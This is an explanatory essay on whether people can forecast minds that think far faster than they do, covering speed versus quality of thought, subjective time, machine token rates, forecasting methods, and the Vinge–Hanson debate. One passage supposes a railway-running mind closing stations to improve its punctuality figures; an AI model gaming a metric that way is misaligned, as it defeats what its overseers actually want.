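# Can people predict minds that think far faster than they do?

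## What does it mean for a mind to think far faster than a person?

A mind that thinks far faster than a person does far more thinking in an hour than the person does. Whether people can predict what such a mind will do is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence. The mind might be a computer program, a simulated brain or, in thought experiments, an ordinary person whose thoughts run quicker. Most writers have approached the question through superintelligence, the general name for minds well beyond the human level, and they have often failed to distinguish a mind that has human thoughts sooner from one that has thoughts no person would reach. The distinction matters because several arguments about prediction work for only one of these kinds of mind.

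### Speed, copies and quality

Thought throughput is the amount of thinking a system does per unit of clock time. It equals the speed of one line of thought multiplied by the number of lines running in parallel. A thousand human-speed copies of an engineer have the same throughput as one engineer running a thousand times faster, but they are good at different work. The copies can check a thousand bridge designs in an hour, one each. The fast engineer can finish in about an hour a calculation that would take a human-speed engineer six weeks of unbroken thought, even if every step depends on the one before. The copies cannot, because each has had only an hour to think. The speed ratio, which is how many times faster than a person a mind runs through the same reasoning, measures only this second ability. Adding copies raises throughput but does not change the speed ratio.

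Neither number measures how good the thinking is. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than just faster. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand dog-years of experience.

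The rhetorical question is persuasive partly because dogs store so little of what they figure out. A person with a thousand years could invent notation, write things down and use both to think, and might come to reason in ways that nobody does today. So if a mind accumulates what it learns, speed can eventually improve the quality of its thinking, though speed and quality are still different things at any one moment.

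The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a distinction similar to Vinge's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines his quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom adds a third form, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, describes this form as especially good at tasks that break into parts, which is roughly what one would expect of parallel copies.

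### Subjective time

Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed ratio: how much thinking time has passed for the fast mind.

| Speed ratio | One clock minute | One clock hour | One clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 42 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 1.1 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 114 years | 2,740 years |

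A mind that thinks 10 times faster than a person can do a long working day's thinking during that person's one-hour lunch. At 1,000 times faster, it gets five and a half years of thinking time in a weekend. At a million times faster, it gets eleven and a half days in one second, which is more than most people ever spend on one decision. These figures assume the mind never sleeps or waits for anything, so they are upper limits on what it could get done.

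### How fast people and machines run now

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the information throughput of human behaviour is only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A skilled typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded memorises which of roughly 2^65 arrangements the cube is in within 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds managed 18. The activities they list range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

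*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains such a number as the uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking does not. The number therefore measures the rate of behaviour and is a poor guide to the thought behind it. For example, someone who thinks for ten minutes and then says "no" has produced about one bit. Zheng and Meister expected the claim to upset people, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* points to at least one such response.

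A rate of behaviour is useful for forecasting, though, because it also measures how much an observer fails to predict. The typist's 10 bits per second are the information that a reader who knows English and has seen the text so far still can't predict. If a system produces the same kind of text ten times as fast, the reader fails to predict ten times as much information each second.

The quickest way to get a large estimate of a machine's speed advantage is to compare hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses this gap to argue for a 10,000-fold advantage. If a chip needs a thousand transistor flips in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, then a billion flips a second can do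 the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times a neuron's hundred.

The allowance of a thousand steps is generous, but it covers only the strength of the spike as it travels. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt would need many more than a thousand further steps in series. If it needed a thousand more, the advantage would fall to 5,000. They offer the comparison as a bound on what physics permits, and say it does not predict what simulating a neuron in full would take. The argument is reasonable as a bound, but it does not give the speed of any existing machine.

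*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post written when NVIDIA's H100 was the newest AI chip, argues that a chip's clock speed doesn't measure how fast a model thinks. The clock of a graphics chip (GPU) ticks about once a nanosecond, but nothing useful finishes in one tick. Fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on the slightly older A100, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to be close to fully used. A large model runs some 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. That takes 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second, each of which has to wait for the one before. The chip can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this parallelism doesn't speed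 up any single line of thought. The post concludes that the models of its day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

Its logic has held up better than its figure of 50 tokens a second. Many leading models still run near that speed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison from September 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 52 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 79. But 50 isn't a physical limit. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so memory traffic largely determines the speed, and chips that keep the weights in fast on-chip memory run much faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports an independently verified 981 tokens a second for the open model Kimi K2.6, 23 times the speed of the median provider of the same model. Amazon claims up to 2,200 for its coding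 model Ergo, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Even at that rate, each token takes about 450 microseconds, during which a one-gigahertz clock ticks 450,000 times.

A comfortable speaking rate for instruction is 160 words a minute. If a token is 0.4 to 0.75 words, 52 tokens a second is about 8 to 15 times that rate, and 2,200 tokens a second is about 330 to 620 times. The machines of late 2026 therefore produce text at speeds that fall between the first two rows of the table.

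It is harder to say how fast models think, because they differ in how much they write to reach an answer. On its index of test results, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output tokens, 27,000 per task against 78,000. Claude Sonnet 5 writes about 1.5 times as fast as Astra, but at its highest effort setting it uses 118,000 tokens per task. At the measured rates, Sonnet would write for about 25 minutes per task and Astra for 9, and Sonnet scores lower.

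Measuring a speed ratio cleanly requires running the same reasoning at two speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes nearly that. OpenAI reports that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, runs up to 14 times faster in this mode than in its standard service. The fast version's advantage over the slow one is speed, which is what Vinge meant by "weak" superhumanity. Anyone who could forecast the slow version's answer to a question could also forecast the fast version's, if they finished the forecast in time.

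The higher rows of the table are for hardware that nobody has built. In the discussion under the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on AI chips calculates that a model of 175 billion weights, with a separate arithmetic circuit for each weight, could run a million or more times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. Someone objects that the time light takes to cross that much silicon would limit a single shared clock to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer answers that one would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, and they did not settle the question. The same discussion includes an example of quality without speed. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only with orders of magnitude more thinking time.

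### Waiting for the world

Thinking is only part of getting anything done. A companion page on the Yudkowsky and Soares website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, has a homely illustration. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip is 2.5 times faster, and no vehicle could make it more than 3 times faster. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a job and a mind does that part *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

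1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes 90% of the time on a job, thinking a million times faster makes the job only ten times faster. The rest of the time is spent growing cells, moving arms and sending messages. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is nearly 19 hours of subjective time for a mind thinking a million times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the limit is weaker than it looks, because thought can replace some of the waiting for experiments. A fast mind can learn more from old data, run many rough tests at once, or design a device that works whatever the experiment would have shown. This seems right in principle. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan, a saving of 13%, after its researchers kept working to speed up the slow steps. They add that most of the mapping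 happened in the last two years, with better methods, so perhaps a quicker mind would have found those methods early. How much the waiting can shrink probably varies a lot between fields.

The delays only partly help a forecaster, because they reduce the number of things a fast mind can do in a clock day but also give it more time to think about each one. A mind at 1,000 times human speed that waits a day for a laboratory result has 2.7 years of thinking time to plan for all the results it might get.

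### What there is to forecast

Suppose such a mind takes over the timetable of a national railway. An observer could try to make an act forecast, which names the particular thing the mind will do next, such as moving the 8:15 to another platform. A less confident observer could assign probabilities to possible acts, such as a 30% chance that the first change falls on the northern line and a 5% chance that it affects a night train. An outcome forecast predicts the result of the mind's acts rather than the acts themselves, such as average delays under three minutes by March. The observer could also forecast what the mind will not do.

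Probabilities for the acts, together with knowledge of where each act leads, give a forecast of the outcome:

P(outcome) = Σ P(act) × P(outcome | act).

An observer can predict an outcome without being able to predict the act that produces it. If a thousand timetables are equally likely and each has a 99% chance of cutting delays, the observer can be 99% sure of shorter delays while giving the timetable that is chosen only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Vinge's Principle, the claim that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do because if you could you would be as smart, is only about predicting acts, not outcomes.

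Some forecasts of what the mind will not do rest on what is impossible, and others rest on its goals. However fast or clever the mind is, it cannot write a timetable that gets a train to its destination before it departs. But a forecast that it will not close half the stations to improve its punctuality figures is a guess about its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, and is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of them.

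Whatever they are predicting about a fast mind, forecasters will mostly give probabilities, and the first test of these is calibration, which means that about 70% of the things given a probability of 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without understanding the mind's reasoning. If a mind is equally likely to choose any of a thousand railway timetables, someone who gives each a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but has told the railway almost nothing. Or suppose two forecasters are predicting events that happen half the time. One always answers 50%, while the other answers 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. Both are calibrated, but the second knows more. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), reflects this difference. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the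 second scores 0.09, where lower is better. An observer who can't follow a mind's reasoning can therefore stay calibrated by giving vague forecasts, but loses the ability to give precise ones.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes a long record. Out of 100 forecasts made at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 61 and 79 come true, so a few dozen cases are weak evidence. A fast mind may supply cases quickly, but it may also change between them. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a two-week-old record describes the mind as it was 38 subjective years earlier.

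A mind's speed affects forecasts of its behavior in two ways. First, the amount of thinking the mind does between the forecast and the event often matters more than the clock time. If it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, a forecast for the next minute has to cover about 17 hours' worth of human thought. Second, the mind keeps thinking while the forecaster works. If the forecast takes an hour to make, the mind will have done about 42 days' worth of thinking before the forecast is ready.

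If a mind differs from a person only in speed, a person with no deadline who knew everything the mind started from could in principle follow its reasoning. One hour of reasoning at 1,000 times human speed would take her 42 days of nonstop thought. At a million times human speed, it would take 114 years, and hiring more people would not help where each step depends on the last. Extra time alone would not close a gap in quality. An observer who cannot follow the reasoning today will still be unable to follow it in 42 days, unless she has learned to think better in the meantime.

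## How do people predict one another, and does the method work on a faster mind?

People predict one another with a few shortcuts rather than by following each other's reasoning step by step, even when they think at the same speed. A pedestrian doesn't know what an approaching driver is thinking about, but she expects him to stop at the red light, and she is nearly always right. Because these shortcuts don't require following someone's thoughts, some of them might also work on a mind that thinks too fast to follow.

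### How people forecast people

A chess player can try to predict her opponent's next move by imagining that she has his aims and his view of the game, and seeing what she would play. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986, this is a central part of how people understand one another's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the process as feeding pretend beliefs and goals into one's own decision-making and attributing the result to the other person. The predictor doesn't need a store of facts about human psychology, because she uses her own mind as the model.

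Theory theory, the rival view, holds that people do have such a store, in the form of a mostly tacit theory of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists this as one meaning of "folk psychology". Someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can deduce in one step that he is happy. Defenders of simulation reply that the rule has exceptions (perhaps the dollar fell out of his sister's purse), and that people notice these by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place. Hybrid accounts, which give both processes a role, are now common.

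Whether people use simulation or theory may not matter much for predicting other people, but it does for predicting unfamiliar minds. Simulation works only if the predictor's own mind, given the other's beliefs and goals, produces roughly what the other's would, whereas a theory doesn't require the two minds to be alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who pictures a yellow banana by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her own visual system. Someone like her could predict a mind quite unlike her own if she knew enough about it.

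Having the right mental machinery doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson studied circumstances in which people mispredict their own behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are the same circumstances in which people make up explanations for what they did.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting any system. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the laws of physics will do to the system, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes the system will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

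Dennett gives rules for applying the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it wants survival, comfort, freedom from pain and whatever it thinks will bring these about. The predictor also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires. The predictor then expects the agent to do what serves its desires given its beliefs.

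The resulting forecasts are usually coarse. Dennett says that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the opponent will probably play one of those. If there are 35 legal moves, all equally likely, identifying the right one takes 5.1 bits of information. If there are only six, it takes 2.6. So assuming that the opponent is trying to win removes about half of the uncertainty. Similarly, we can't use the stance to predict a stock trader's exact trades, but it may let us be very confident that he won't buy utilities today.

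Dennett defends this coarseness with a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating many physical details, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. The Earthling can ignore these details because a man who means to come home will adjust to most of what happens on the way.

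People also predict from roles, norms and past conduct, often without considering what anyone thinks. A bus driver will stop at the marked stops whether or not he likes his job. A colleague who has been late to the last nine meetings will probably be late to the tenth. This kind of prediction requires a record of past conduct or knowledge of an institution, but hardly any psychology.

### Inferring the goal from the steps

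Dennett's rules don't say how confident a predictor should be about an agent's goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned a version of the intentional stance into a calculation. Planning takes a goal and finds steps that lead to it. Inverse planning takes the steps someone has made and finds the goals that would make them sensible, using Bayes' rule:

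P(goal | steps) ∝ P(steps | goal) × P(goal).

The model calculates the middle term by assuming that the agent usually, but not always, takes good steps. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* is how much the step helps with the goal and *β* is how reliably the agent picks the best option. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses steps at random, and at a very high *β* it almost always picks the best one.

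Suppose a tourist leaves her hotel for either a museum or a café, and both are equally likely. If she wants the museum, she will turn east at each corner with probability 0.9. If she wants the café, the probability is 0.2. She turns east at the first corner, so the museum is 82% likely, and after a second eastward turn it is 95% likely. To predict her next turn, an observer weights what she would do under each goal by the probability of that goal: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 87% for east.

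In the experiments, people watched a simple figure move through a maze-like space towards one of several marked places, and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The best versions of the model matched their average ratings closely, with correlations above 0.9. A version that assumed one fixed goal did worse when the figure doubled back, because people took this as a sign that it had changed its mind. In another experiment, people predicted the figure's path in a new situation from its earlier behaviour, and the model fit those judgements too.

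This is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct, because a model that matched human judgement perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes.

### How accurate are these predictions?

One of the largest tests of social prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 variables, collected up to the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers then scored the predictions on data the teams hadn't seen.

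The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody, and 1 is a perfect forecast. At 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than with that guess. The winning methods, some of which used elaborate machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables that an expert picked.

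Human movement looks much more predictable. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used three months of records from 50,000 mobile-phone users, which located each person hour by hour to the nearest phone mast. Given someone's past movements, the uncertainty about where they would be next was about 0.8 bits, as if they were choosing between fewer than two places. The authors converted this into a ceiling on accuracy with a result from information theory called Fano's inequality. If *S* is the uncertainty in bits and *N* the number of places a person visits, the highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, satisfies

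*S* = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1),

where H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. For someone with 75 places and 0.8 bits of uncertainty, Π comes to 93%, which is also the average they report.

The 93% is an upper limit on what any method could achieve with those records. Guessing that a person was in their usual place for that hour was right about 70% of the time. Location is also easy to predict, because people spend most of their hours at home or at work, and a phone mast covers a wide area. Even if a person's neighbourhood can be predicted for 93% of hours, each letter she types still carries about one bit of uncertainty.

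*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a Meta language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people it had not seen before, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person actually made. Models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks gave about 57%. Centaur beat these specialised models in nearly every experiment, but its predictions of a person's next choice were still very uncertain.

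Critics doubt that Centaur predicts by modelling how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) found that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, when people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to always choose the same option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur mostly kept making the choices the original participants had made. It may therefore depend largely on patterns in earlier choices. That would be good enough for predicting more people in the same experiments, but it could fail for a mind that differs from all of those people, for example in how long it has had to think.

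### A familiar mind at a thousand times the speed

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future in which human minds at first change only in speed. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson expects typical ems to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. It is uncertain whether anyone will ever build one, but ems are a useful example here because their minds would be similar to ours, as simulation requires.

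Suppose a woman's old friend becomes an em at that speed, and somebody offers him a job. Her mind still resembles his as much as before. If the job is in advertising and he would immediately reject any job in that field, she can imagine his answer in a second. But if the decision is difficult and he takes one minute of her time to make it, he has 17 hours to think, and she would need 17 hours to simulate all of his thinking.

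Simulating someone's reasoning means making every inference that he makes. If Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television, a predictor works out that Tom thinks Fido enjoys television by drawing that conclusion herself. In everyday life, people simulate only the first few steps and hope that the rest won't change the answer. A chess player who thinks at 1,000 times human speed and gets three minutes per move has the equivalent of 50 hours to think. A human opponent who imagines herself in his seat for three minutes will find the moves that he considered at the start of those 50 hours.

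His situation also becomes harder to imagine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon distinguishes imagining yourself in another person's situation from imagining being that person in their situation. To do either for her friend, the woman must imagine a life in which a sentence that takes her five seconds to say takes him 83 minutes to hear. By the end of a week, she would have to simulate a man who has lived another 19 years, mostly in the company of other fast minds.

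She could avoid part of the problem by running a saved copy of her friend. At his speed, the copy could consider the offer for 17 hours in the same minute. This would still be prediction by simulation, but the simulation would run outside her own head. The copy's answer would arrive at the same time as his, though, unless she learned of the offer before he did or ran the copy faster. The copy would also need to match his current state, which a week-old one wouldn't.

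Folk psychology in the form of rules is less sensitive to speed, because the predictor only has to convert the durations and doesn't have to repeat the reasoning. People want to sleep about once a day, so an em that faithfully copies human tiredness will want to sleep about once every 86 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. If the friend usually takes a night to calm down after an argument, he may be ready to talk again in half a minute. But the conversion works only for lengths of time that people already know about, and no one has observed how a person changes over 500 years of uninterrupted experience.

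The intentional stance still works on a faster mind, partly because it doesn't require the observer and the agent to think by the same mechanism. Dennett starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, then revises downward for forgetfulness, fatigue and conclusions the agent fails to draw. A fast mind has more time to draw conclusions, so an observer should revise less. The fast mind still has to wait for information from outside, and someone who knows what it has seen can make a fair guess at its basic beliefs.

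The difficulty is working out what a rational agent would do. When Dennett narrows the chess moves to half a dozen, he relies on the predictor to see the merits of each, but an opponent who has analyzed the position for 50 hours may see the merits of a seventh. The coarse forecasts also have to cover more thinking when the mind is faster. If we predict that a human trader won't buy utilities today, the trader has only a few working hours to change their mind, while a trader thinking at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 2.7 years.

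Inverse planning has the same difficulty, since the observer needs to know which steps would make sense for each goal. But speed helps somewhat, because a fast agent takes its steps sooner. The tourist's goal became 95% likely after two turns. If an agent acts a thousand times as often as a person, an observer with a recording may identify its current goal within moments, though the answer will go out of date just as quickly if the agent also changes goals a thousand times as often.

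### When past conduct goes stale

The same is true of predicting from a record. If an em makes 20 noteworthy choices per subjective day and its habits last one subjective year on average, an observer would see about 7,300 choices before a typical habit changed. Those choices would take a year at human speed and 8.8 hours at 1,000 times human speed. Evidence arrives 1,000 times as fast from the faster em but stays relevant for only a thousandth as long, so the speed ratio cancels out.

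At a high speed ratio, the forecaster can therefore still have as much evidence about any one habit, but she has less clock time to use it. She can't read 7,300 choices carefully in 8.8 hours, so a program would have to count them, and a forecast based on the count would be useful for hours rather than months.

The cancellation holds only if the mind acts as fast as it thinks. If the em can place only one order a day with a human supplier, 2.7 subjective years pass between orders, and a habit that lasts a subjective year will probably be gone before the observer has seen it twice. She learns more from the record of a mind that acts quickly than from the record of one that thinks quickly but has to wait for the outside world before it acts.

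Knowledge of a fast mind would go out of date more slowly in some cases. Hanson argues that minds become less flexible with experience, so an old em's habits might last for many subjective years. He also expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred highly productive people. Someone who has watched a thousand copies of the same accountant handle a tax return knows a lot about how the next copy will do it, particularly if each starts from the same saved state. A copy restarted from that state doesn't age between jobs, so records of its earlier runs don't go out of date.

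The Fragile Families results suggest a rough comparison for an em that keeps running. At 1,000 times human speed, an em would experience the six years between the last survey data and the predicted outcomes in 53 hours. This doesn't show that an em is as unpredictable two days ahead as a child is six years ahead, because a child grows up in that time, and evictions and job losses depend on landlords and employers, who act at human speed. The em would have six years' worth of thoughts, but only about two days of outside events would happen to it.

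How well roles and norms predict an em's behavior depends on who enforces them. An em that runs a city's bus timetable still has to publish it when passengers need it, so a forecast based on that duty is as good as it would be for a human planner. But norms among the ems themselves, such as what counts as good manners, could change within a month of clock time, which is 83 years for a society at that speed.

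### Are superhuman minds unknowable?

Vinge claimed that minds beyond the human level would be unknowable to people, which is a much stronger claim than saying they would be hard to predict. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list. Hanson introduces the exchange in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

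Vinge's claim about unknowability was never meant to apply to ems, people whose minds have been transferred to a computer. Vinge, who wrote two of the posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), says there that the most conservative form of this transfer, called uploading, gives only weak superhumanity. Outsiders would see a kind of superhuman being, but the uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves". So if a sped-up person is hard to predict, the reason is not the unknowability Vinge had in mind.

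A popular argument about stronger minds held that posthumans, the participants' word for whatever comes after people, will be to us as we are to insects. Since insects understand nothing about people, the argument went, people will understand nothing about posthumans. The programmer Hal Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, and asked instead whether an insect's built-in model of the world predicts people at the model's own level of detail. Some insects' models seem to do this. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom try to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthumans while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts.

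Finney's argument refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but his test is very lenient. He judges the insect's model in the model's own terms, so nothing it leaves out can count against it. The omissions include some of the most important things people do to insects, such as using insecticide on cockroaches or planning to plough up a butterfly's meadow.

The butterfly's behaviour is also closer to a good policy than to a prediction. If one person in a hundred who comes near it tries to catch it, a forecaster who was certain of an attempt every time would have a Brier score of 0.99, nearly the worst possible. The butterfly does well anyway because flying away takes little effort and being caught would kill it. Natural selection produced this policy by killing off butterflies with worse ones. People have no such history with superhuman minds, and the insects on Finney's list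 are the ones whose policies happened to work.

The analogy also fails when the question is about speed. A housefly reacts several times faster than the person chasing it with a newspaper, and when the person wins, it is by thinking better. So the comparison can't show how a slower mind fares against one that is merely faster.

In *Re: The Singularity*, a reply to Finney, Hanson (1998) pointed out that people would love ants if they could offer them syrup for cleaning the dust out of a chalked area. Ants could do the work, but people have no way to ask them. People understand language, so a posthuman could ask them for what it wanted and offer something in return. If it also explained its plans, people would not have to infer them to predict what it would do, but they would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

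In his commentary on Vinge, Hanson argued more generally that any creature able to think abstractly should be able to understand minds above its own level, at least in general terms. In his view, a goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, and he thought it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. But he found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. Nick Bostrom, another commentator, also thought that people could partly understand superhuman minds, mainly through those minds' values.

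Part of Vinge's reason was that he pictured a superhuman whose conscious part is no deeper than a person. Vast unconscious processes would supply extraordinarily good intuitions, and the conscious part would decide what to do with them. If superhumans are like this, ordinary psychology might predict what they do with their intuitions, but not the intuitions themselves. Similarly, a gifted doctor's patients can predict that she will treat whatever she thinks is wrong with them, but not what she will think it is.

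Hanson's position is more persuasive, partly because it is compatible with Vinge's mild claim. "Less knowable than in the past" could mean anything from slightly less accurate forecasts to almost no forecasts. In another message in the same thread, Hanson objected to the idea that a predictable posthuman would be no different from a wind-up toy. He wrote that "a vast region of predictability" lies between a wind-up toy and an incomprehensible god. Neither he nor Vinge tried to measure where in that region a superhuman mind would fall. Understanding a mind in general terms is also far from enough to predict its specific actions. For example, most people understand what a chess grandmaster is trying to do, but few could predict her next move.

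General understanding also takes time, though the participants discussed this less. James Ganong compared people trying to understand posthumans to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that nobody could say anything meaningful about posthumans yet. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, drew the opposite lesson, because children work full time at understanding adults and nearly all of them succeed. Hanson argued that humanity had spent only a tiny fraction of its time on posthumans and should understand them better with more effort.

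The reply works for a gap in quality if the posthumans stay roughly the same, as adults do while a child grows up. It is much weaker for a gap in speed. If a child spent 18 years studying minds that run at 1,000 times human speed, those minds would have the equivalent of 18,000 years to change into something else. Another message in the July 1998 thread *Re: The Singularity* argues that bigger and faster minds would be understandable in principle and eventually in detail, but that the understanding might be obsolete by then, as if an old 8086 processor were trying to break codes that a far newer chip changed every day. Breaking an old code still lets the codebreaker read old messages, but it helps with new ones only if the sender has kept something the same.

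## Is it provably impossible to predict a mind that out-thinks you?

Vinge admitted that he had no conclusive argument for his claim that superhuman minds are unknowable. Others have since offered a proof of a narrower claim, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, and they often cite theorems from computer science in support. The theorems are sound, but most of them don't address whether one slow observer can predict one fast mind.

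### The argument from copying

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its exact moves without a machine's help.

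The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this idea into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Then she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

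He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He adds that statistical forecasts can still do better than random guessing.

The word "consistently" matters because the proof rules out only a perfect record, and a person can predict most of a superhuman player's moves without being nearly as good. Suppose she predicts each move correctly 90% of the time, her mistakes are independent of one another, and a game lasts 40 moves. She will predict a whole game correctly only about 1.5% of the time. If she played the moves she predicted, in nearly every game she would make at least one move that the program wouldn't have made, and one bad move can lose a game of chess.

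Someone who can predict a mind's decisions can make the same decisions herself only if her predictions are detailed enough. For example, she may predict that a mind will post the correct solution to an equation, but she can't post it herself unless she knows the solution.

The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is weaker. If a beginner saw each of Deep Blue's moves a minute early, she could predict and copy them all, but she would still be a beginner. The same is true if she runs a second copy of the program on her laptop. Arbital includes the condition "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't. The proof needs such a condition, because otherwise a person with a good enough computer is a counterexample.

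Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his further conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that all of them would be legal, because a programmer can write a chess program that considers only legal moves. That kind of prediction is enough for some purposes.

### Games with a known best move

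The definition in the last step requires the superintelligence to be smarter than any person, but some tasks can't be done better than people already do them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best way to play.

Noughts and crosses is one such domain. If one player has two crosses in a row and the third square is empty, the other player must block it unless they can win at once. A child can predict that a superintelligence trying not to lose will put its nought there. The child is then as good as the superintelligence at this game, even though the superintelligence is far smarter, because extra intelligence can't improve on perfect play.

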